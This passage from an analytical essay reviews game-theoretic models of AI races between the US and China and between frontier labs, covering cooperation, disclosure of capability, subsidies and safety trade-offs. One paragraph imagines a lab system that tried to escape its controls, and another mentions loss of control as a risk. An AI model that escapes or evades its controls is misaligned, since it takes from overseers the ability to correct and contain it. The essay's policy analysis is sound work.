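Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue until AGI arrives. In each round, which might be a year, there is a probability p that it does not. The countries then collect a return from ordinary progress: C for each country if both are at the baseline, D for each if both accelerate, and F for one that accelerates alone. If they choose their speeds once and keep to them, both staying at the baseline is an equilibrium when

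((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F

For example, suppose g is 6 and c is 5, so that the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries played only once. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint holds as long as it earns at least 0.11 a year more than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn at least 1 a year more. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

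That conclusion assumes that caution earns more than acceleration before AGI arrives. If faster releases win customers, the country that thinks AGI is distant may be the one that starts the race. Suppose g is 2, c is 5, and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 a year. A country that puts the chance of AGI at 20 per cent a year expects four years of extra returns, worth 2. That is less than the 3 it loses when AGI arrives, so it stays at the baseline. A country that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects 19 years of extra returns, worth 9.5. That exceeds the same loss, so it accelerates for the commercial returns.

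Restraint becomes much easier if countries can respond to each other. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If ordinary progress pays the same at either speed, the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive reduces to

(1 − p)g < c

A country that breaks the arrangement gains g only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it loses c from the resulting race no matter when AGI arrives. Even the believer with a g of 8 keeps to the arrangement unless it thinks AGI is more than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive within the round. A round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice and react, so the threat works only if countries can detect acceleration, as Abraham and colleagues stress.

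In this version p doesn't depend on the speed the countries choose, so accelerating changes who gets to AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives. If accelerating did bring AGI sooner, a country that valued early arrival would have another reason to accelerate, and one that mainly feared the danger would have another reason not to.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a sequence of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might provide), repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Root also adds cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, which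 could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation.

Repeated play therefore makes matters worse in Root's sequence, whereas the grim trigger makes restraint easier. This may be because the threat of later punishment does little to deter a country that expects a new weapon or a successful first strike to settle the contest.

A sceptic also has reason to fear its rival's belief because that belief could lead to a strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if states think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to wage war to keep a rival from getting it. A believer might bomb a sceptic's data centres to prevent a breakthrough that the sceptic considers impossible, and the sceptic would have to prepare for such an attack however certain it was of its own view.

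### Whether talk of a race creates one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote several American calls to race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

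In RAND's model, an American warning about a race could cause one. Suppose Chinese leaders are sceptical about AGI and will accelerate only if they think the chance of American acceleration is above 60 per cent. They put it at 50 per cent. Washington then declares that it must win the race. If a government that plans to accelerate is twice as likely to say this as one that doesn't, the Chinese estimate rises to 67 per cent and China accelerates. Americans who had predicted that China would race would see it happen, and might conclude that Chinese leaders had believed in AGI all along.

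Those who think China is already racing have some evidence too. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that if the United States paused alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

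Others describe a different contest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals, and that private investment drives American innovation while state planning drives China's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that constraints on the industry and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Abraham and colleagues, like VandeHei, point to China's interest in spreading AI through its economy.

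These accounts are compatible, since Alibaba can pursue superintelligence while the government concentrates on factories and hospitals. Wu's roadmap is good evidence of what one company wants investors and customers to hear, but weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But a government that cares mainly about putting AI to use is not necessarily cautious. Like the country that expects 19 years of ordinary returns, it may release systems quickly because it thinks AGI is too far off to worry about.

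Defenders of race talk can also reply that keeping quiet would achieve little. If China will accelerate anyway, an American government with the sceptic's payoffs gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it has good reason to rally support at home. And if American investment has already convinced Chinese leaders that the United States is racing, a speech saying so does not change what they believe.

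Beijing should give little weight to some of the talk about a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has invoked the race with China to argue against regulations on the use of copyrighted material. A company with that motive would talk about a race whether or not the US government planned to accelerate, so Beijing can learn almost nothing about government policy from its statements. It can learn more from a recommendation to Congress or an official plan.

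The critics are right that talk can start a race, but it does so only if the other side is already close to its threshold. A Chinese leadership that put the chance of American acceleration at 20 per cent would raise its estimate to only 33 per cent after the same declaration, and would stay at the baseline. It is harder to show that American talk has already had this effect. A rise in Chinese spending after an American declaration would fit the critics' account, but it could also come from Chinese companies competing for customers.

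Governments can also talk to each other directly. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the topics of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Baliga and Sjöström's results suggest that such meetings help if different kinds of government would say different things there. If both sides only deny that they want to dominate, neither learns much, because a government committed to racing would say the same.

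A country can also reduce its own fear of losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In RAND's model, these measures raise B, the payoff from coming second. If the believer's B rose from 2 to 22, its g would fall from 8 to 4, and it would no longer accelerate against a rival it trusted to hold back.

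The United States could do this without China's agreement, but Chinese leaders would have to interpret it correctly. Abraham and colleagues recall the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself and alarms a rival that can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An American programme to defend against AI-enabled weapons would use many of the same researchers and chips as a programme to build them, and might make China think the United States was more likely to be accelerating.

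## Safety when rivals can see each other's capability

A government that wants to calm a race might show its rival how advanced its own programme is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this can backfire, because teams that know each other's capabilities may take less care than teams that don't. Later work showed that the result depends on how much luck affects who wins. It also depends on whether the rivals share evidence about their capabilities, the prize or the danger.

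### Capability minus safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability.

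A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The laggard would then expect about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lost. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

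If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If neither knows even its own, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| What two teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Own capability only | 33% | 67% | 56% |
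| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Two pairs of teams from the first column show why openness can help or harm. If the capabilities are 2.0 and 1.9 and each team knows only its own, the stronger team is confident enough to choose full safety. If both capabilities are public, it has to protect a lead of 0.1, so it chooses a safety of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.6 when it can't see its rival's capability, which gives a 40 per cent chance of disaster. When it can see it, the team knows its lead is large enough to choose full safety, and there is no risk of disaster.

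Secrecy is therefore dangerous when both teams are weak, and openness when they are close in capability. As μ grows and capability counts for more, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ. Openness therefore does more harm than secrecy when μ is large.

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They suggested that teams share more of their knowledge when capability and enmity are low and keep it private otherwise, but conceded that secrecy can hinder trust.

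Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three conditions. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a commitment by developers to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If developers promise half, and each considers a rival's donation only 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the same effect on safety as an enmity of 0.625. In the first column, the risk with both capabilities public then falls from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the commitment after learning each other's capabilities.

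### When luck also decides the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If a state's score is ahead by d, its odds of winning are exp(md) to 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a state that gives up 0.1 of safety against an otherwise identical rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent.

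For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Solving their model for several levels of decisiveness gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness, m | 3 | 5 | 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability known | 0% | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| Own capability only | 28% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
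| Both capabilities public | 18% | 39% | 55% | 49% |

Disclosure lowers the risk by ten percentage points when m is 3 and raises it by about six when m is 20. With these values of μ and e, disclosure makes almost no difference in a race without luck, the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

In a race without luck where μ is at least 1 + e, their formulas imply that public capabilities are the more dangerous when

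μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e)

With an enmity of 0.5, μ has to be above 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube instead of the first square, which would raise the threshold to 2.42, but the cube doesn't follow from the formulas.

States that disclose their capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners on safety. The next table gives the chance of disaster for different gaps in capability when both states can see the gap and enmity is 1.

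| Gap in capability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 60% | 57% | 47% | 17% |
| m = 20 | 90% | 79% | 59% | 14% |
| No luck | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety of 2/(me), up to 1. Making luck more important therefore raises their safety quickly, because a small cut in safety no longer gives much of an advantage. A state that knows only its own capability reacts less, because it was never sure that a small cut would decide the race.

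A larger gap can also increase the risk. If m is only 2 in the same example, two equally capable states take full care and the risk is zero. But a state that is behind by 1 still has a fair chance of winning, so it lowers its safety to 0.64, and the risk rises to about 8 per cent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar pattern in a race where states can deploy at once or wait until they understand the technology better. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a good enough chance of succeeding, the laggard takes the risk of deploying at once. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

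The loser's carelessness can matter too, for instance if both states run dangerous tests before either wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes the race riskier, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the example without luck where neither capability is known, the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent when it depends equally on both states' safety.

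### What the historical cases support

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy between rivals who seem far apart. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up.

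Their example of openness between close rivals is Sputnik. Before the launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. Afterwards he made the programme urgent, and an American satellite followed within four months. The timing fits the theory, but Sputnik also changed how much prestige Americans attached to a satellite, so it wasn't only evidence about Soviet capability. The size of an arsenal or the date of a launch also doesn't show how much safety either side gave up.

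Decisiveness is hard to measure even in hindsight. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how sure people were about what development would require. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it. An earlier draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), suggested that an AI race would be more decisive if known algorithms and more computing power were enough than if researchers still had to find the right algorithm.

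Rivals could easily disagree about m, which measures how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both know m, but they note that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. The following example extends their model to open disagreement. Suppose two states with equal capability and an enmity of 1 can see each other's capability. If both think m is 5, each chooses a safety of 0.40, and if both think it is 20, each chooses 0.10. If the first thinks m is 20 and the second thinks it is 5, they choose 0.27 and 0.34 respectively. The second state, which expects luck to matter more, lowers its safety from 0.40 because its rival chooses less. If the second state is right about m, the disagreement raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent.

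### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader can share its discoveries as well as evidence of how advanced it is. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which a laggard stops its research and receives technology from the leader in return. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't build weapons.

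In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Research costs money and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing.

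The leader gives up some of the profit from exclusive knowledge, but it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting, and the leader has already tested whatever it shares.

Whether the rivals agree depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

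This pattern requires ordinary discoveries to be valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a pact. The race for transformative AI must also have high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's loss from 4 to 1 a period, no gap in capability made a pact work, because the leader had too little to lose from a race.

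Paying the laggard to stop research can fail where sharing technology with it works. A laggard that stops and receives only money falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses to stop. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the pact survives even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when failures are very damaging.

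The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is their historical model. In 1958, American intelligence judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft of the treaty and accepted it only after the superpowers added articles promising access to civilian nuclear technology. The parallel with AI is incomplete because nuclear weapons already existed, so the superpowers were asking others to forgo a known prize. Some research also suggests that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons.

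### Evidence about the prize

Stafford and Trager assume that both states agree on what winning and losing would mean. Their example can be extended to a believer that leads a sceptic by one discovery. The believer thinks the loser will lose 4 a period, and the sceptic thinks the loser will lose 1. The believer is willing to share and the sceptic is willing to stop, so the pact works at a gap of one, where two believers would race. If the believer then convinces the sceptic that the loss would be 4, the sceptic resumes research and the pact collapses, although it would survive if the gap were two discoveries.

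In a race without a pact, persuading a sceptic can also increase total effort, because the rivals then value the prize more equally, as in the earlier lottery example. Economists have modelled contests with equal and unequal values, but applying their results to rivals whose values converge through shared evidence is an inference. The claim that greater effort would reduce safety is a further inference, because those models don't include a disaster.

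Evidence about what it takes to reach the prize could also make a race more decisive. Stafford and Trager argue that openness is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, not only because they know who is ahead. Suppose a published result convinced two states that more computing power was all they needed, and decisiveness rose from 5 to 20. In the earlier example with public capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 39 to 55 per cent, even though neither state had become more capable or valued the prize more. This is again an inference, because Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races that differ in decisiveness but don't model the arrival of such news. Stafford and Trager leave to future work how one side's innovation might encourage the other as "proof of the possible".

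### Evidence about the danger

Evidence that a technology is dangerous can slow a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, when the average harm from a disaster goes up. Stafford and colleagues studied the probability of a disaster instead. In one of their examples, a leader and a laggard with fairly low enmity can each deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build. If each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both deploy. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only a safer, weaker version.

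Suppose the true risk is 21 per cent but both states think it is 15 per cent. Sharing evidence of the true figure could persuade them to wait. Stafford and colleagues compared technologies whose risks both states already knew, so it takes a small inference to apply their thresholds to states that revise their estimate of the risk.

Because of these same thresholds, sharing safety research can do harm. A technique that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions, raising the overall chance of disaster, whereas one that made deployment almost safe would lower it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially. When enmity is high, however, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case even a small improvement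 helps.

Evidence of greater danger restrains a state only if holding back makes that state safer. In Tan's race, it would not stop a player that expected its rival to deploy anyway. Rivals may also struggle to share such evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

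A single disclosure can change several of a rival's beliefs. Suppose a laboratory reported that its new system had done a year of research in a week and had then tried to escape its controls. A rival would learn that the laboratory was ahead, which might make the rival give up or gamble. It would also learn that the prize was closer than it had thought, which might make it work harder, and that the technology was hard to control, which might make it more careful. None of these models allows all three beliefs to change at once, so they can't predict which effect would be strongest.

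## Safety when one rival values the prize more or fears the danger less

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model start with a fixed capability and agree about the stakes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let rivals buy their capability instead, and allow them to disagree openly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Each side buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. An amount Xₚ spent on performance and an amount Xₛ spent on safety produce

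p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and the exponents α and β measure how well it scales. If α is 0.5, four times as much safety computing doubles s. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s.

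Jensen and colleagues chose this form for performance because experiments show that neural networks improve with computing power in roughly this way. They concede that there is far less research on how safety scales.

A side's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if no disaster happens, and a disaster costs each side d. With computing at a price of r per unit, a side expects

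u = σq − (1 − S)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

where σ is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that side wins and S is the overall chance of avoiding one. In one version of the model only the winner can cause a disaster. In the other version either side can, so safety requires both to be careful.

The players may disagree about A. A player that thinks A is high believes safety is easy to achieve for both itself and its rival, whereas each of Tan's players trusted its own system more than its rival's. The model has no general closed-form solution, so Jensen and colleagues computed the players' best replies repeatedly until they settled, and checked each claim at many parameter values. Their claims are therefore regularities found in these computations rather than proven theorems.

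### Whom a subsidy should help

If a government or a cloud company lowers the price of computing for identical players who pay the same price, a disaster becomes more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller. Doubling both safety work and performance work multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ is above α/β. In that case, as both players buy more computing, the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety work raises it.

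A large enough discount for one player can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, provided that d is above zero. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured player can use its cheap computing for safety. Smaller discounts can do harm. For example, let α, β, A, B and r all be 1, let θ be 2 and d be 0, and suppose only the winner can cause a disaster. Solving the model for two players who agree about everything gives:

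| Price for the favoured player | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| Chance of disaster if it wins | 13.7% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Chance of disaster if its rival wins | 13.7% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 13.7% | 14.1% | 11.5% |

When the favoured player pays half the price, it becomes only slightly safer, while its rival cuts back on safety to keep up and still wins 40% of the time. When the favoured player pays a tenth of the price, the rival cuts back on safety even more but seldom wins.

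Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern when one player is better at producing performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive player is safer than giving its rival the same subsidy whenever θ is above −1. If either player can cause one, subsidizing the more productive player is safer only when θ is high. When θ is low, both players would have invested in safety without a subsidy, and widening the gap between them leads the less productive one to invest less in safety. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy can be safest.

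They also found that subsidizing the more cautious player, which thinks safety is harder, is better than subsidizing its rival if only the winner can cause a disaster and the players' estimates of A are far enough apart. The next example keeps these assumptions and sets θ at 1 and the true A at 10. The cautious player knows the true A, its rival overestimates it, and a subsidy halves the price.

| Chance of disaster | Rival thinks A is 20 | Rival thinks A is 1,000 |
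|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 19.7% | 48% |
| Subsidy for the cautious player | 18.4% | 41% |
| Subsidy for the rival | 18.5% | 51% |

A rival that thinks A is 1,000 spends very little on safety, so the subsidy helps mainly by making that rival less likely to win. This benefit is much less certain if either player can cause a disaster, because the careless rival can then cause one even if it loses. When the rival thinks A is 20, the two players behave almost alike, so it hardly matters which one gets the subsidy. If θ were 2 instead, helping a player only slightly more cautious than its rival would raise the risk, much as helping one of two identical players did.

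Jensen and colleagues conclude that helping a somewhat more cautious player "often decreases safety". The chart for this claim supports a narrower one, because it compares subsidizing one player with subsidizing the other, not with subsidizing neither.

### Turning a larger prize into a cheaper race

Jensen and colleagues give both players a prize of 1, so neither is a believer. The following extension adds one. If a side values the prize at V and a disaster costs it D, its payoff is Vσq − (1 − S)D − r(Xₛ + Xₚ). Dividing by V doesn't change which choice is best, and gives

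σq − (1 − S)(D/V) − (r/V)(Xₛ + Xₚ)

This is the original payoff with the loss from disaster changed to D/V and the price of computing changed to r/V. A player that values the prize twice as highly therefore behaves like one that fears disaster half as much and has a subsidy covering half the price of computing.

Some published results therefore already apply to a believer. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues study two players, one of which thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, and let either buy computing at half price. When the less fearful player gets the discount, it is in the same position as a believer who values the prize at 2 against a sceptic who values it at 1.

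In one of their examples, where either player can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the less fearful player makes the race safer at every θ than giving it to the more fearful one. This is because the less fearful player responds more to competition. A lead relieves the pressure on it, while the more fearful player won't give up as much safety to catch up. But the ranking reverses at high θ when safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive. In another example, where only the winner can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the less fearful player is better only at moderately high θ.

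The rescaling also shows which claims apply to a believer. When both sides come to value the prize more, computing becomes cheaper relative to the prize and fear weakens, but the claim about a common price covers only the first change. Both changes tend to raise the risk if θ is above α/β, but they work against each other if θ is below it. The claim about a very large discount for one player doesn't automatically cover an extreme believer, because the believer's fear shrinks along with its price. The claims about productivity and about opinions of A give no direct guidance when rivals differ only in how much they value the prize, since dividing by V leaves A and B unchanged.

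### A small case that can be solved

None of these comparisons shows what happens when one of two sceptics becomes a believer. To find out, set α, β, θ, A and B to 1 and suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. A side's chance of avoiding a disaster then equals the share of its computing power that it spends on safety. Let k₁ and k₂ be the shares that the two sides spend on performance, which are also the chances of disaster if each wins. The best-reply conditions reduce to

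k₁ = q₂(V₁ + D·k₂)/((V₁ + D)(1 + q₂))

the same equation with the numbers swapped, and

k₁/k₂ = √((V₂ + D)/(V₁ + D))

The price of computing cancels out. The last equation implies that, in this case, the side that values the prize more always takes the smaller risk. If both sides value the prize at V, the chance of disaster is 1/(3 + 2D/V). The table assumes a disaster cost of 1 and a sceptic that values the prize at 1.

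| Believer's value | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer's chance of winning | 50% | 65% | 80% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster if the believer wins | 20% | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Chance of disaster if the sceptic wins | 20% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 20.0% | 20.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Chance of disaster if both held the believer's value | 20% | 25% | 29% | 31% |

A race between a believer and a sceptic is slightly more dangerous than one between two sceptics if the believer values the prize only somewhat more than its rival does. It becomes safer than the race between two sceptics once the believer values the prize about 2.6 times as highly as its rival.

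If the believer's value is 10, the risk rises when the rivals agree on either one's value. It goes from 13 to 31 per cent if the sceptic adopts the believer's value, and to 20 per cent if the believer adopts the sceptic's.

To show why a believer whose value is 2 has so little effect, the next table gives the results of applying each half of the rescaling separately to one of two sceptics.

| Change to one side | Its chance of winning | Overall chance of disaster |
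|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20.0% |
| Disaster cost halved | 51% | 22.6% |
| Price of computing halved | 64% | 18.5% |
| Both, which makes it a believer | 65% | 20.7% |

Halving one side's disaster cost gives that side more reason to hurry, and its rival gains nothing to offset that. Halving the price for one side gives it a lead, which lets it spend a larger share on safety. The lead also makes that side more likely to win, so overall safety depends more on its precautions and less on those of its hard-pressed rival.

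A subsidy can therefore make disaster more likely if it goes to the side that seems more cautious. When the believer values the prize at 2 and the sceptic values it at 1, halving the sceptic's price eliminates the believer's lead and raises the chance of disaster from 20.7 to 22.6 per cent. Halving the believer's price instead lowers the chance to 16.8 per cent.

### What tips the balance

The believer makes the race safer only if it can turn its conviction into a lead. When it values the prize at 10, it buys about 15 times as much computing power as the sceptic. If a shortage of chips leaves both sides with the same fixed amount, the believer can get ahead only by moving computing power out of safety, and the chance of disaster rises from 13 per cent to 26 per cent. Two sceptics with the same fixed amounts would still face a 20 per cent chance.

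The balance also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If the harm is 3 instead of 1, the believer must value the prize about 5.2 times as highly as the sceptic before the race becomes safer than one between two sceptics. If a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize, valuing the prize more can't make the believer less afraid of further harm, and a value of 2 lowers the risk from 33 to 31 per cent.

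A steeper conflict between safety and performance can reverse that last result. When D is zero, a believer is equivalent to a player with cheaper computing, so the earlier table for θ = 2 applies. In that table, a believer with a value of 2 raises the risk from 13.7 to 14.1 per cent, and only a much stronger believer lowers it.

If either side can cause a disaster, the sceptic's corner-cutting matters even when the believer wins. With θ back at 1 and a disaster cost of 0.2, the risk is 45.7 per cent for two sceptics, 46.3 per cent when one values the prize at 2, and 50.2 per cent when both do. The solution no longer holds when the believer's value reaches 5, because the sceptic would rather stop than run a programme that seldom wins and puts the sceptic in danger. Jensen and colleagues' model doesn't let players leave the race, so it can't show what happens then.

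*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Raising the maximum private risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they did so. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a lead leaves room for safety and that a rival who is behind takes more risks, but it doesn't test whether people who value a prize more behave differently.

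Roussel and colleagues provide formulas for the same two forces when a state must either race or pause. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a state that values winning twice as highly has half the C. With a winner-take-all prize, little technological uncertainty and a rival that pauses, a state pauses too if

C ≥ 5.18 × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1

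Here a state's chance of losing would be its rival's chance of winning an even-handed race. If the sides are evenly matched, a state pauses when C is at least 1.6. If one side would win 80 per cent of the time, the leader pauses when C is at least 0.04, but the laggard pauses only when C is at least 3.1.

Roussel and colleagues leave the case where rivals disagree about the cost to future work, but their formula can be applied to it. Suppose C is 2 for a sceptic and 1 for a believer. In a level race, the sceptic would join a mutual pause and the believer would not. If the believer is far enough ahead to win 80 per cent of the time, the believer would join and the sceptic would not. Which rival blocks the pause therefore depends on who is ahead.

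### How the number of firms changes the effect of resources

A subsidy that helps in a race between two rivals may do harm in a race among more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

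When AGI has negative expected value to the firms, they race for it only if there are more than a critical number of them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, told UChicago Harris (2026) that they race because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, the same reason that applied to Tan's follower.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also lower the chance of doom when AGI arrives, because developers have room to work on safety alongside capability, but if there are more, they raise that chance. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting computing power.

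Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that a more crowded race is more dangerous, but lets each new laboratory bring its own computing power. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing for safety work and chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research. When the number of laboratories rises from two to three, the share used for capability research rises from 11 to 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 per cent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

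In Gan's model, all three laboratories value the prize equally, so increasing the prize resembles a race in which every laboratory comes to believe the prize is large. When the extra prize for winning rises from a quarter to half of everything the laboratories stand to gain, the chance of catastrophe rises from 49 to 75 per cent. At three quarters, it is 81 per cent.

Making development safer also makes laboratories less afraid, so they move faster. In Gan's model, requiring all three laboratories to spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. If safety research instead becomes more productive, their extra speed cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

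The two models differ more on what one cautious firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize and the number of laboratories. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent. This lowers the risk to 57 per cent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would.

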